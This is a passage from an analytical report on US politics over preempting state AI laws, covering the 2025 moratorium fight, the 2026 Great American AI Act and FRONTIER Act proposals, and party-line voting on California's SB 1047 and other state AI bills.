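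The conservative campaign may have mattered more for the other Republicans. Many of them would probably have followed a public request from Trump to keep the moratorium. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted the president, advising him to stay neutral. Trump stayed silent, but there is no independent evidence that Davis was the reason. The president may have cared more about passing the budget bill before his 4 July deadline than about one provision in it.

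### How closely the allies worked together

Some of the cooperation between left and right was open and formal. Blackburn and Cantwell co-sponsored an amendment, and state lawmakers from both parties signed the same letter. The 130 organisations ranged from Greenpeace, the NAACP and a national teachers' union to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies and Center for Arizona Policy. Two safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, were among the four groups that led the organisations' letter, and the Future of Life Institute also signed it.

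Bannon and Davis seem to have acted separately from the unions and safety groups. Davis and the AFL-CIO both called the compromise worse than the original on the same day, but Bullock and Arnold's analysis was already public, so they could easily have reached that view independently. Nguyen describes Davis and Bannon working with Senate staff and the White House, not with unions or safety groups. The governors also wrote as Republicans, and no Democrat signed their letter.

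The deal suggests that the alliance had no central leadership. Blackburn negotiated it without Common Sense Media, her natural ally, and Bannon did not plan to fight it until Davis phoned him. If Blackburn had been acting for a coordinated coalition, someone would probably have checked the text with lawyers before she said she was pleased with it.

The allies had also agreed on little beyond removing the provision. Amba Kak, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said it was easy for everyone to agree on "what we don't want" and harder to say what they did want. Bannon told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "completely unregulated AI" in the hands of a few men. One of the men he named was Amodei, who had just campaigned against the same moratorium.

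Safety advocates had particular reason to be cautious about their victory. Transformer credited Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI with helping to change Blackburn's mind, but called the result more a win for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. It guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. The guess can't be tested, but the compromise supports it. Blackburn asked for exceptions for children and performers but was ready to accept five years without new state rules on frontier models in any state that took the money. She returned to the safety advocates' side only when her exceptions turned out to be doubtful.

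### Cruz's explanation of the defeat

Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He then said that those who "hated the moratorium" were China, Newsom, the leader of a teachers' union, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use Democratic states to impose "woke AI". Before the vote, he had told Republicans that removing his provision would help the left's "DEI speech police", a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

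Cruz's account is partly accurate. A teachers' union signed the letter of 30 June, many progressive groups campaigned against the deal, and IAPP's account suggests that outside organisations were decisive. But Brown and O'Brien noted that Cruz left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators. He also left out Heritage, Greene, Bannon and Davis. By Public Citizen's count, Republicans outnumbered Democrats by one among the state lawmakers who wrote to Congress.

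His claim that the compromise would have passed easily is also doubtful. Gross reported on Monday afternoon that Hawley, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Jerry Moran of Kansas were likely to vote against the moratorium, and Paul had said he would support an amendment to remove it. If those four had joined all 47 Democrats, they would have removed it by 51 votes to 49, even with Blackburn on Cruz's side. Nguyen's sources thought Cruz had the votes that morning, and he might have won over one or two of the four with the new exceptions, but the margin would have been narrow.

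Cruz had also tried to keep Blackburn's support without giving up the clause that worried her. If IAPP is right that she asked him to remove it, he could have saved the deal on Monday by agreeing. He did not mention his decision to keep the clause when he listed the opponents.

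## Whether the alliance held in later preemption fights

After the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025, Republican leaders tried several other ways to limit state AI laws. The allies had found the moratorium easy to oppose together because it offered them nothing in return, and the attempts of late 2025 were similar. In June 2026, however, a Republican and a Democrat proposed strict federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for three years of preemption, and the allies had to decide which state laws they cared about most.

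### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do it. Many of the people who objected had also opposed the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing preemption, and Josh Hawley and two Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, spoke against it. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another bill to put it in, and the defence bill passed without it.

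Congress never voted on the idea, so it is unclear how many Republicans would have sided with the governors. Opponents also needed fewer Republicans than in July. A defence bill, unlike the budget bill, needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could threaten to block it.

Trump then acted alone with an order on 11 December that created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, much as Cruz had proposed. DeSantis objected that an executive order cannot override state legislation, and Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also defended the states' power to regulate AI. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast, and makes the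 same legal argument as DeSantis.

The order also called for White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state laws but leave child-safety laws alone. This exception addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium from Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the amendment against it. Later in December, she announced her own plan for a single federal rulebook, with protections for children, creators and conservatives. She had already said in July that Congress should preempt the states once it had passed protections like these, but she was now openly working on a replacement for state laws.

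In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The White House was sceptical of any plan with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). This left little to offer Democrats, and an ordinary bill could not pass the Senate without some of their votes.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

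Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium in the House, spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill with him. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, an AI model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Trahan, who had previously been a strong supporter of more oversight, therefore joined because of a new event.

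On 4 June, Trahan and Obernolte published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before formal introduction. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them, including Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan and Obernolte argued that an AI law would last only if it was "written by both parties".

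The draft's main duties applied to AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Each would have to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and protecting its models' weights. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a company would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

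Each of these companies would also have to hire a private auditor, called an independent verification organization, to check whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. The draft authorised $100 million a year for this office, which was then receiving $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026).

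Bullock found two serious gaps in the draft. It did not clearly require a company to improve safeguards that an auditor had judged inadequate, and its whistleblower protection covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An employee who told the government about a dangerous model that broke no law could still be fired, although SB 1047 would have protected them. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems.

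The draft had 45 sections, some of them meant for other constituencies. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The Commerce Department would study whether the government pressures AI companies to restrict speech, a common conservative complaint. Schools and community colleges would get grants for teaching about AI. But Bullock noted that the draft contained no protections for children.

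### Which state laws it would have blocked

In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, enforce general laws such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, and let people sue over defective products. State attorneys general could also help enforce the new federal duties and request the companies' incident reports and audits.

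Trahan's office named five state laws that the draft would override in whole or in part. The office said the draft would "federalize" three of them, the frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), because the draft contained similar duties. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The other two were California laws. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other, which the draft would override only in part, covers the labeling of AI-generated images, audio and video.

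Bullock thought the list would be much longer in practice. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before releasing it, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Courts had never interpreted "specifically regulating" in a preemption law, and Bullock expected them to look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not ban the sale of meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do.

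The same reasoning could apply to a state law that requires the operator of a children's chatbot to stop it from encouraging self-harm. Such a law is written to regulate the use of AI, but a court might decide that it regulates development if the operator could comply only by having the model retrained. Bullock thought this put Idaho's chatbot law and similar laws at risk. He was nearly certain that the draft would override parts of the Texas law that Greg Abbott had signed in June 2025, including a ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. General laws against such material would survive, as Trahan's office said, but a rule about how companies build their models would not.

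He was even more concerned about laws that did not exist yet. He expected states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny, and the draft would block them. Trahan's office answered that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. Bullock feared that the federal rules of 2026 might become permanent even if they proved inadequate. Congress would have to renew the preemption for that to happen, since the states would otherwise regain their powers. But three years is a long time in AI, and an extension might be easier to pass than a better law.

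### Who rejected the draft

Before the draft was released, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that had helped defeat the moratorium, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. When the draft appeared, the group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared Congress would again take away their power to legislate.

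Brendan Steinhauser, the conservative strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's bipartisan sponsorship and its attention to catastrophes and to losing control of AI systems. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and thought that states had already done far more for child safety and consumers. His objection is good evidence that the cross-ideological alliance was more than a set of separate interests, because he was defending laws outside his group's main concern, though he might have said the same to keep child-safety groups as allies.

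House Democrats disagreed with one another in public. On the day of the draft's release, the leaders of their commission on AI, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said they could not support it because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and that it could not even be "the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu, who was vice chair of the Democratic caucus, later said the commission spoke only for itself and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency. He objected partly because he thought she had not built enough support among members and outside groups. He promised his party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a Democratic framework by the end of the year.

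Bullock thought this criticism was misguided. He considered the draft's plan for frontier safety the best federal plan published and thought most other bills in Congress would do little. The commission also had a partisan reason to wait. Democrats hoped to win the House in November and could then write a law while conceding less to Republicans. Trahan was willing to change the draft, but she told reporters on 9 June that something needed to happen that year (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

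Republican leaders did not back it either. Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill rather than to Obernolte. He did not say which state laws he wanted to override or for how long.

AI companies' views are less clear. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry groups as well as from labour and civil society. Both accounts could be right, because a company with a large safety team might welcome federal duties that a smaller competitor would find expensive.

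OpenAI had published its own plan two days before the draft appeared. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the plan's main idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns recent and pending state laws into national ones. This is close to Trahan's method, since Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. The plan shows that OpenAI, which had argued in 2024 that California should leave frontier safety to the federal government, was now willing to accept state laws as a model for federal ones, though the plan did not endorse the draft.

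### How a trade can divide the allies

Under the moratorium, a parent worried about chatbots, a union worried about jobs and a researcher worried about biological weapons would all have lost something, so none of them had to weigh their own cause against the others'. The June draft offered mainly frontier safety rules in exchange for preemption, and those rules mattered much more to the researcher than to the parent or the union.

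Bullock's article shows why someone concerned about catastrophes might accept this. He argued that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to oversee frontier developers properly. Illinois, for example, will require companies to hire outside auditors, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because the companies will choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, federal regulators could ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for audits. Bullock saw a similar weakness in California's law, under which xAI had published only a brief and general safety plan.

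This case depends on federal officials being willing to use the powers. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would run the system, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thought the powers would still be useful if a later crisis made the government take the risks more seriously. Under the draft, however, a union or child-safety group would immediately give up state laws in exchange for federal powers that might go unused and that addressed a danger that was not its main concern.

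Unions had a more complicated choice. The draft threatened them less than the moratorium had, because it included disclosures about layoffs and left general workplace laws in place. But the disclosures would only tell workers why they were losing their jobs, and a union that expected states to do more had little reason to help Congress restrict the states.

Congress could also divide the alliance by exempting laws on children and performers while overriding the states' frontier safety laws. Blackburn and Cruz tried a version of this in June 2025, but Blackburn withdrew her support when she came to doubt that the exemptions would work. The December order similarly made an exception for child safety.

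Bullock predicted that if federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk, most of the safety community would support the draft or stay neutral, as would some other opponents, including child-safety advocates. He had co-written the analysis that helped undo the Blackburn–Cruz deal, and he still thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written. But he also criticized people who rejected its approach outright, because federal officials had started to regulate frontier AI without any law designed for the purpose.

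His main example was the Trump administration's use of export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock took no position on whether the decision was wise, but argued that the government had improvised it with powers meant for other purposes and given the company no fair hearing. Safety advocates who agreed with him now had a reason not to wait for a better bill.

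### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Trahan, Obernolte and their colleagues replaced the frontier safety parts of the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes requirements that increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in SB 1047, would have to publish reports on their models and report serious incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a published safety plan and an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed auditor.

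The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The company could demand a hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would give companies some protection against improvised decisions like the one on Fable 5.

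The sponsors narrowed the preemption to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people use AI. The summary leaves it unclear whether the preemption covers existing frontier laws, because it refers to "new" obligations but also names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as the kind it targets. It also mentions no three-year limit, so the preemption, though much narrower, might last longer.

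This was close to the exchange Bullock had wanted, and it won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights and technology advocacy group, backed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. So did Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In a statement also carried by Capitol Releases, Purser recalled having concerns about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. AVERI's enthusiasm is unsurprising, since the bill would make such audits compulsory.

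Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock's prediction was therefore only partly right. The narrower exchange softened the opposition, but at least one leading safety group still defended the states' powers even though the bill offered much of what it wanted from federal law.

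Obernolte remained the bill's lead sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him arguing that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophe. A year earlier, he had wanted to suspend most state AI laws with no federal replacement. His position changed at least as much as Trahan's.

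### Plans to keep stronger state laws

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. It would make federal rules a floor, so states could keep or pass more protective laws. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also make federal rules a floor. That bill would require safety plans and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

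| Plan | State laws it would block | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, with tiers and emergency orders |
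| Trahan's update, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal rules | An updated version of the July duties |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, emergency orders |

Maloy's support matters beyond her one vote because she was a Republican defending both federal safety rules and state powers, which few people in the 2025 alliance had needed to do. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy said that companies should "show they've done their homework" before releasing powerful systems, and that the proposal left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. But the outline was not yet a bill, and no other Republican had put their name to it.

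Trahan's move to a floor brought her closer to the Democrats who had rejected her June draft. The Democrats' recent win of both houses of Congress probably influenced her, since they now needed fewer concessions to bring a bill to a vote. A floor lacks much of what Obernolte and Scalise wanted, because companies could still face stricter rules in California than elsewhere.

Democrats have not agreed on much else. In November, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, described a long list of plans. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named protection from data centres' energy costs as a priority. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and a law to make clear that companies can be liable for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an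 independent AI regulator. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath.

Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations" that would still encourage innovation. In 2024, she argued that California should leave frontier models to the federal government. If she still believes this, she may be more comfortable than many of her colleagues with a federal ceiling on state rules.

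Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed in June that the federal government take a 50% stake in major AI companies, with seats on their boards and the power to block harmful decisions. That month, Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies and spoke of the public becoming "a partner". They had been on opposite sides of the moratorium. Their overlap on ownership suggests that AI can produce more than one kind of unusual alliance, although Sanders wanted control of the companies and Trump spoke mainly about sharing the money.

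Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to add AI rules to must-pass bills instead. This would reverse the roles of late 2025, with Democrats using the defence bill to regulate AI and Republicans objecting to the method.

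### How to tell a lasting coalition from a temporary one

The allies have already agreed on a few things besides stopping preemption. Bullock names two ambitious bills in Congress, both with support from the populist right and Democrats. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced one to protect AI whistleblowers, with Blackburn, Hawley and several Democrats as cosponsors. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the other, which would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing. Neither has become law, and senators risk little politically by sponsoring a bill that leaders never bring to a vote.

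Stronger evidence would come from members refusing a separate deal. Suppose Congress offered to preempt the states' frontier safety laws but exempt every state law on children and performers. If Blackburn and the child-safety groups rejected this offer because of the frontier laws, the coalition would have some purpose beyond its members' own causes. The same would be true if safety groups rejected strong federal audits to save state chatbot laws that did not concern them. If each group accepted once its own laws were safe, the alliance of 2025 was temporary. Blackburn's record suggests that it was, while Steinhauser's objection to the June draft suggests that it was not.

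A federal floor would divide the allies in another way. Rand Paul and many of the Republican governors opposed the moratorium because they wanted states to decide, and a floor would make states that wanted few AI rules accept federal ones. Unions and safety groups don't have that reason to object. A recorded vote on a floor, preferably in a standalone bill, would show how many of the Republicans who opposed the moratorium wanted stricter rules for AI companies and how many only wanted to keep the federal government from overriding their states.

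## Whether party and ideology predict legislators' votes

No legislature has yet held a standalone vote on a federal floor, which would divide the allies, but several have voted on other AI bills. If party and ideology explain positions on AI, Democrats and Republicans should vote differently on those bills, and the members who vote against their party should be those whose general beliefs are closest to the other party's.

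### Party difference on SB 1047

Party difference is the gap between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes on a bill, and ranges from 0 to 100 points. If 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans vote yes, the party difference is 70 points.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the members who voted on SB 1047 on 28 August by name, without their parties. Adding the parties gives this result:

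| Vote | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aye | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| No | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not voting | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| All members | 62 | 17 | 79 |

Among members who voted, 46 of 53 Democrats (86.8%) and 2 of 11 Republicans (18.2%) supported the bill, a gap of about 69 percentage points. In California, a missing vote has the same effect as a no, so it is also reasonable to count the 15 members who did not vote as opponents. Support then falls to 46 of 62 Democrats (74.2%) and 2 of 17 Republicans (11.8%), and the gap narrows to 62 points.

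At least two of the Democrats who missed the vote, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on sick leave, so their absences should not be counted as noes. Ortega had voted for an earlier version in committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Excluding those two and counting the other missing votes as noes, the party difference is 65 points. The way missing votes are counted therefore matters less than their number might suggest.

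Other votes on the same day provide a scale for these figures. Several uncontroversial bills passed 77 to 0, a party difference of zero. On SB 1337, an elections bill, 55 Democrats voted yes and all 17 Republicans voted no, a difference of 100 points among those voting. A closer comparison is AB 2655, which required large online platforms to act against deceptive AI-altered election content. It passed 59 to 8, with only Democrats in favor and only Republicans opposed.

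California's parties can split completely over an AI bill, but they divided less sharply over SB 1047. Seven Democrats voted against it, which is a lot in a legislature where the average Democrat votes "no" less than 1% of the time. Republican support was less remarkable, since only two Republicans voted for the bill.

Another way to judge party's influence is to see how well it predicts each vote. Guessing that all 64 voting members would support SB 1047 gives 16 errors. Guessing that every Democrat would vote yes and every Republican no gives nine, because seven Democrats voted no and two Republicans voted yes. Knowing members' parties therefore removes 44% of the errors on SB 1047, and all of them on AB 2655.

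The recorded totals also appear to include some votes cast after the result was settled. Fortune (2024) first reported the count as 41 to 9, and 41 ayes is the minimum needed to pass a bill. The official count was 48 to 16. Assembly members can add their votes later in the day if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the difference. If so, seven of the ayes and seven of the noes came from members who knew their votes would not change the result.

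### The members who broke with their parties

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. If ideology explains their votes, they should be more conservative than the 46 Democrats who voted yes.

The journal allows a rough check using three other bills voted on that day, about elections, transportation and housing. All 17 Republicans voted no on all three. The seven Democratic opponents of SB 1047 failed to support these bills 5 of the 21 times they could have (24%), compared with 10 of 138 times (7%) for the 46 Democratic supporters.

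This fits the ideological explanation for only some of the seven. Bains, Irwin and Petrie-Norris account for all five missed or opposing votes. Low, McCarty, Rivas and Valencia supported their party's position on all three bills. Three votes on one day are also a poor measure of ideology, because members miss votes for many reasons.

The two Republicans who supported SB 1047, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, don't fit a simple pattern either. Waldron voted for SB 1072, a local government bill that Mathis and 12 other Republicans opposed. The other two Republicans who supported SB 1072, Juan Alanis and Greg Wallis, voted against SB 1047.

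Irwin's record is even harder to explain by ideology. She voted for SB 1047 in the Assembly privacy committee on 18 June and against it on the floor ten weeks later, after Wiener had accepted many of the industry's requests. Her general beliefs probably did not change in that time. She may have voted yes in June only to keep the bill moving, as committee members often do, or the campaign against the bill may have persuaded her.

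### How the noes appeared

SB 1047 met almost no recorded opposition until August, according to the tallies published by LegiScan and FastDemocracy.

| Date in 2024 | Body | Ayes | Noes | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
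| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The June committee vote shows how abstentions can hide a party split. All eight Democrats voted yes, and the three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, had no vote recorded. If abstentions are left out, the party difference can't be calculated because no Republican voted. If they count as noes, the difference is 100 percentage points. All three Republicans voted no on the floor in August, so counting them as opponents in June would probably have been right.

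Senate votes on SB 1047 may also have followed party lines. In May, the Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, and the bill received 32 ayes. Marie Alvarado-Gil, whom Open States listed as a Democrat that month, switched parties in August, and Plural Policy later listed 31 Democrats and nine Republicans. The August vote had nine noes, matching the number of Republicans that month.

A split along party lines is the simplest reading of both totals, though the totals alone do not prove it. If any Democrat did not vote yes in May, a Republican must have voted yes to reach the total. For every Democrat who voted no in August, a Republican must have voted yes or not voted.

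On that reading, most Senate Republicans declined to vote in May and voted no in August. The rise from one no vote to nine would mostly mean that Republicans had become willing to record their opposition, and the party difference would hardly have changed. The bill's text had also changed, so some senators may have had new reasons for their votes. In the Assembly, by contrast, Democrats clearly disagreed with each other. Wiener was a senator, which may have made Senate Democrats more reluctant to oppose him.

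### Three answers on the moratorium

The votes in Congress on the moratorium give very different party differences, depending on what members were voting on.

| Vote in 2025 | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, Democratic attempt to strike the moratorium | All | None | 100 |
| Full House in May, budget bill with the moratorium | 0 of 212 | 215 of 217 | 99 |
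| Senate, amendment to strike the moratorium | 47 of 47 | 52 of 53 | 2 |
| Full House in July, budget bill without the moratorium | 0 of 212 | 218 of 220 | 99 |

The two House floor votes provide almost no evidence of members' positions on AI. The party difference was 99 points both when the bill included the moratorium and when it did not, because members were voting on taxes, health care and the rest of Trump's programme.

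The Senate's 99 to 1 vote was about the moratorium alone, but it is a poor measure of senators' views. CalMatters reported that a small Republican rebellion had already settled the outcome. So the remaining Republicans, including Cruz, had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular provision.

A vote held a few hours earlier could have split much more along party lines. Seven Republicans (Blackburn, Collins, Murkowski, Hawley, Johnson, Moran and Paul) had either sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium or seemed likely to oppose the moratorium. If they had been the only Republicans to join the 47 Democrats, the amendment would still have passed, but with a party difference of 87 points instead of 2. Even if 20 of the 53 Republicans had voted for the amendment, the difference would have been 62 points, about the same as the lower estimate for SB 1047.

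The House committee vote was the most direct test of support for the moratorium, and it followed party lines exactly. But it came within days of the text's publication, before the governors and most of the other Republican critics had spoken against the moratorium. Committee Republicans also had a strong reason to protect their part of the president's bill. The vote shows that party leaders could hold their members together on AI at that stage, but not how many of them would have chosen a moratorium on their own.

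### State votes from 2019 to 2022

Any single bill may be unusual, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, started with 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, 27 of which became law. They found recorded votes for some of these bills, mainly on final passage, and collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022.

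To see whether AI was unusually partisan, they compared these roll calls with votes on other subjects from about the same years. They scored each one with a version of the Rice index, a measure from the 1920s. In its usual form for comparing two parties, the calculation is:

½ × |(Democratic yes share − Democratic no share) − (Republican yes share − Republican no share)|

Among members who voted, party difference is half the gap between the two parties' margins. On SB 1047, the Democratic margin was 0.74 and the Republican margin was −0.64. The gap is 1.37 after rounding, so the party difference is 0.69, or 69 points.

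The formula printed in a footnote to the study takes the absolute value of each party's margin before subtracting. It would give SB 1047 a score of 5 points and a perfect party split a score of zero. This is probably a printing error, since Parinandi and colleagues treat higher scores as a sign of partisan conflict. If they used the printed formula, their scores would measure whether one party was more united than the other.

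If the scores use the usual formula, early AI votes divided the parties very little. The average score then rose, and by 2022 AI votes were more partisan on average than votes on all subjects. Party conflict also grew faster on AI than on other issues. But there were only 32 roll calls over four years, an average of eight a year, so a few contentious bills could account for much of the rise. Parinandi and colleagues make no claim about what caused it.

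Two people then read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or to promote equal opportunity. One example was a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition. The remaining bills formed a second group, mostly bills to promote economic development, such as a Utah plan for universities and companies to work together on AI.

The study recorded each legislator's party and ideology, measuring ideology with scores that place state legislators across the country on one left–right scale. Including both makes it possible to test whether conservatives vote differently from moderates in the same party.

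Party and ideology both predicted votes on consumer-protection bills. In the study's model, a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes, compared with 84% for an otherwise similar Republican. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. Neither party nor ideology had a consistent effect on the other bills, though a real effect could easily be missed in such a small set of votes.

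A legislature's average ideology had no clear effect on whether its state passed AI laws, and California and Mississippi were both among the early states to act. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to pass AI laws, but the evidence for this was weak. States were less likely to pass them when unemployment and inflation were high, perhaps because legislators did not want to seem to favor a technology that might replace workers.

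These findings support the ordinary left–right explanation for consumer-protection AI bills, but the gap between the parties was modest, since most Republicans still voted for them. Only 18% of Republicans who voted on SB 1047 supported it. The difference is large, although the figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a model's estimate for many states and the other is a count from a single chamber.

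The data also predate the debate about frontier models. The list of bills was last updated in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators were voting on issues such as facial recognition, hiring and insurance, and had no reason yet to form a view on whether developers should test models for the ability to help make weapons. The study is therefore better evidence about the politics of algorithmic discrimination than about SB 1047 or the moratorium.

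Final-passage votes also leave out bills that leaders never brought to the floor. If legislatures tend to drop bills that divide Democrats from Republicans, the remaining votes will make AI look less partisan than it is.

### Agreement on risk and disagreement on regulation

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators to try to learn whether they disagree about the dangers of AI or only about the remedy, which votes cannot show. They emailed the survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied.

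| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

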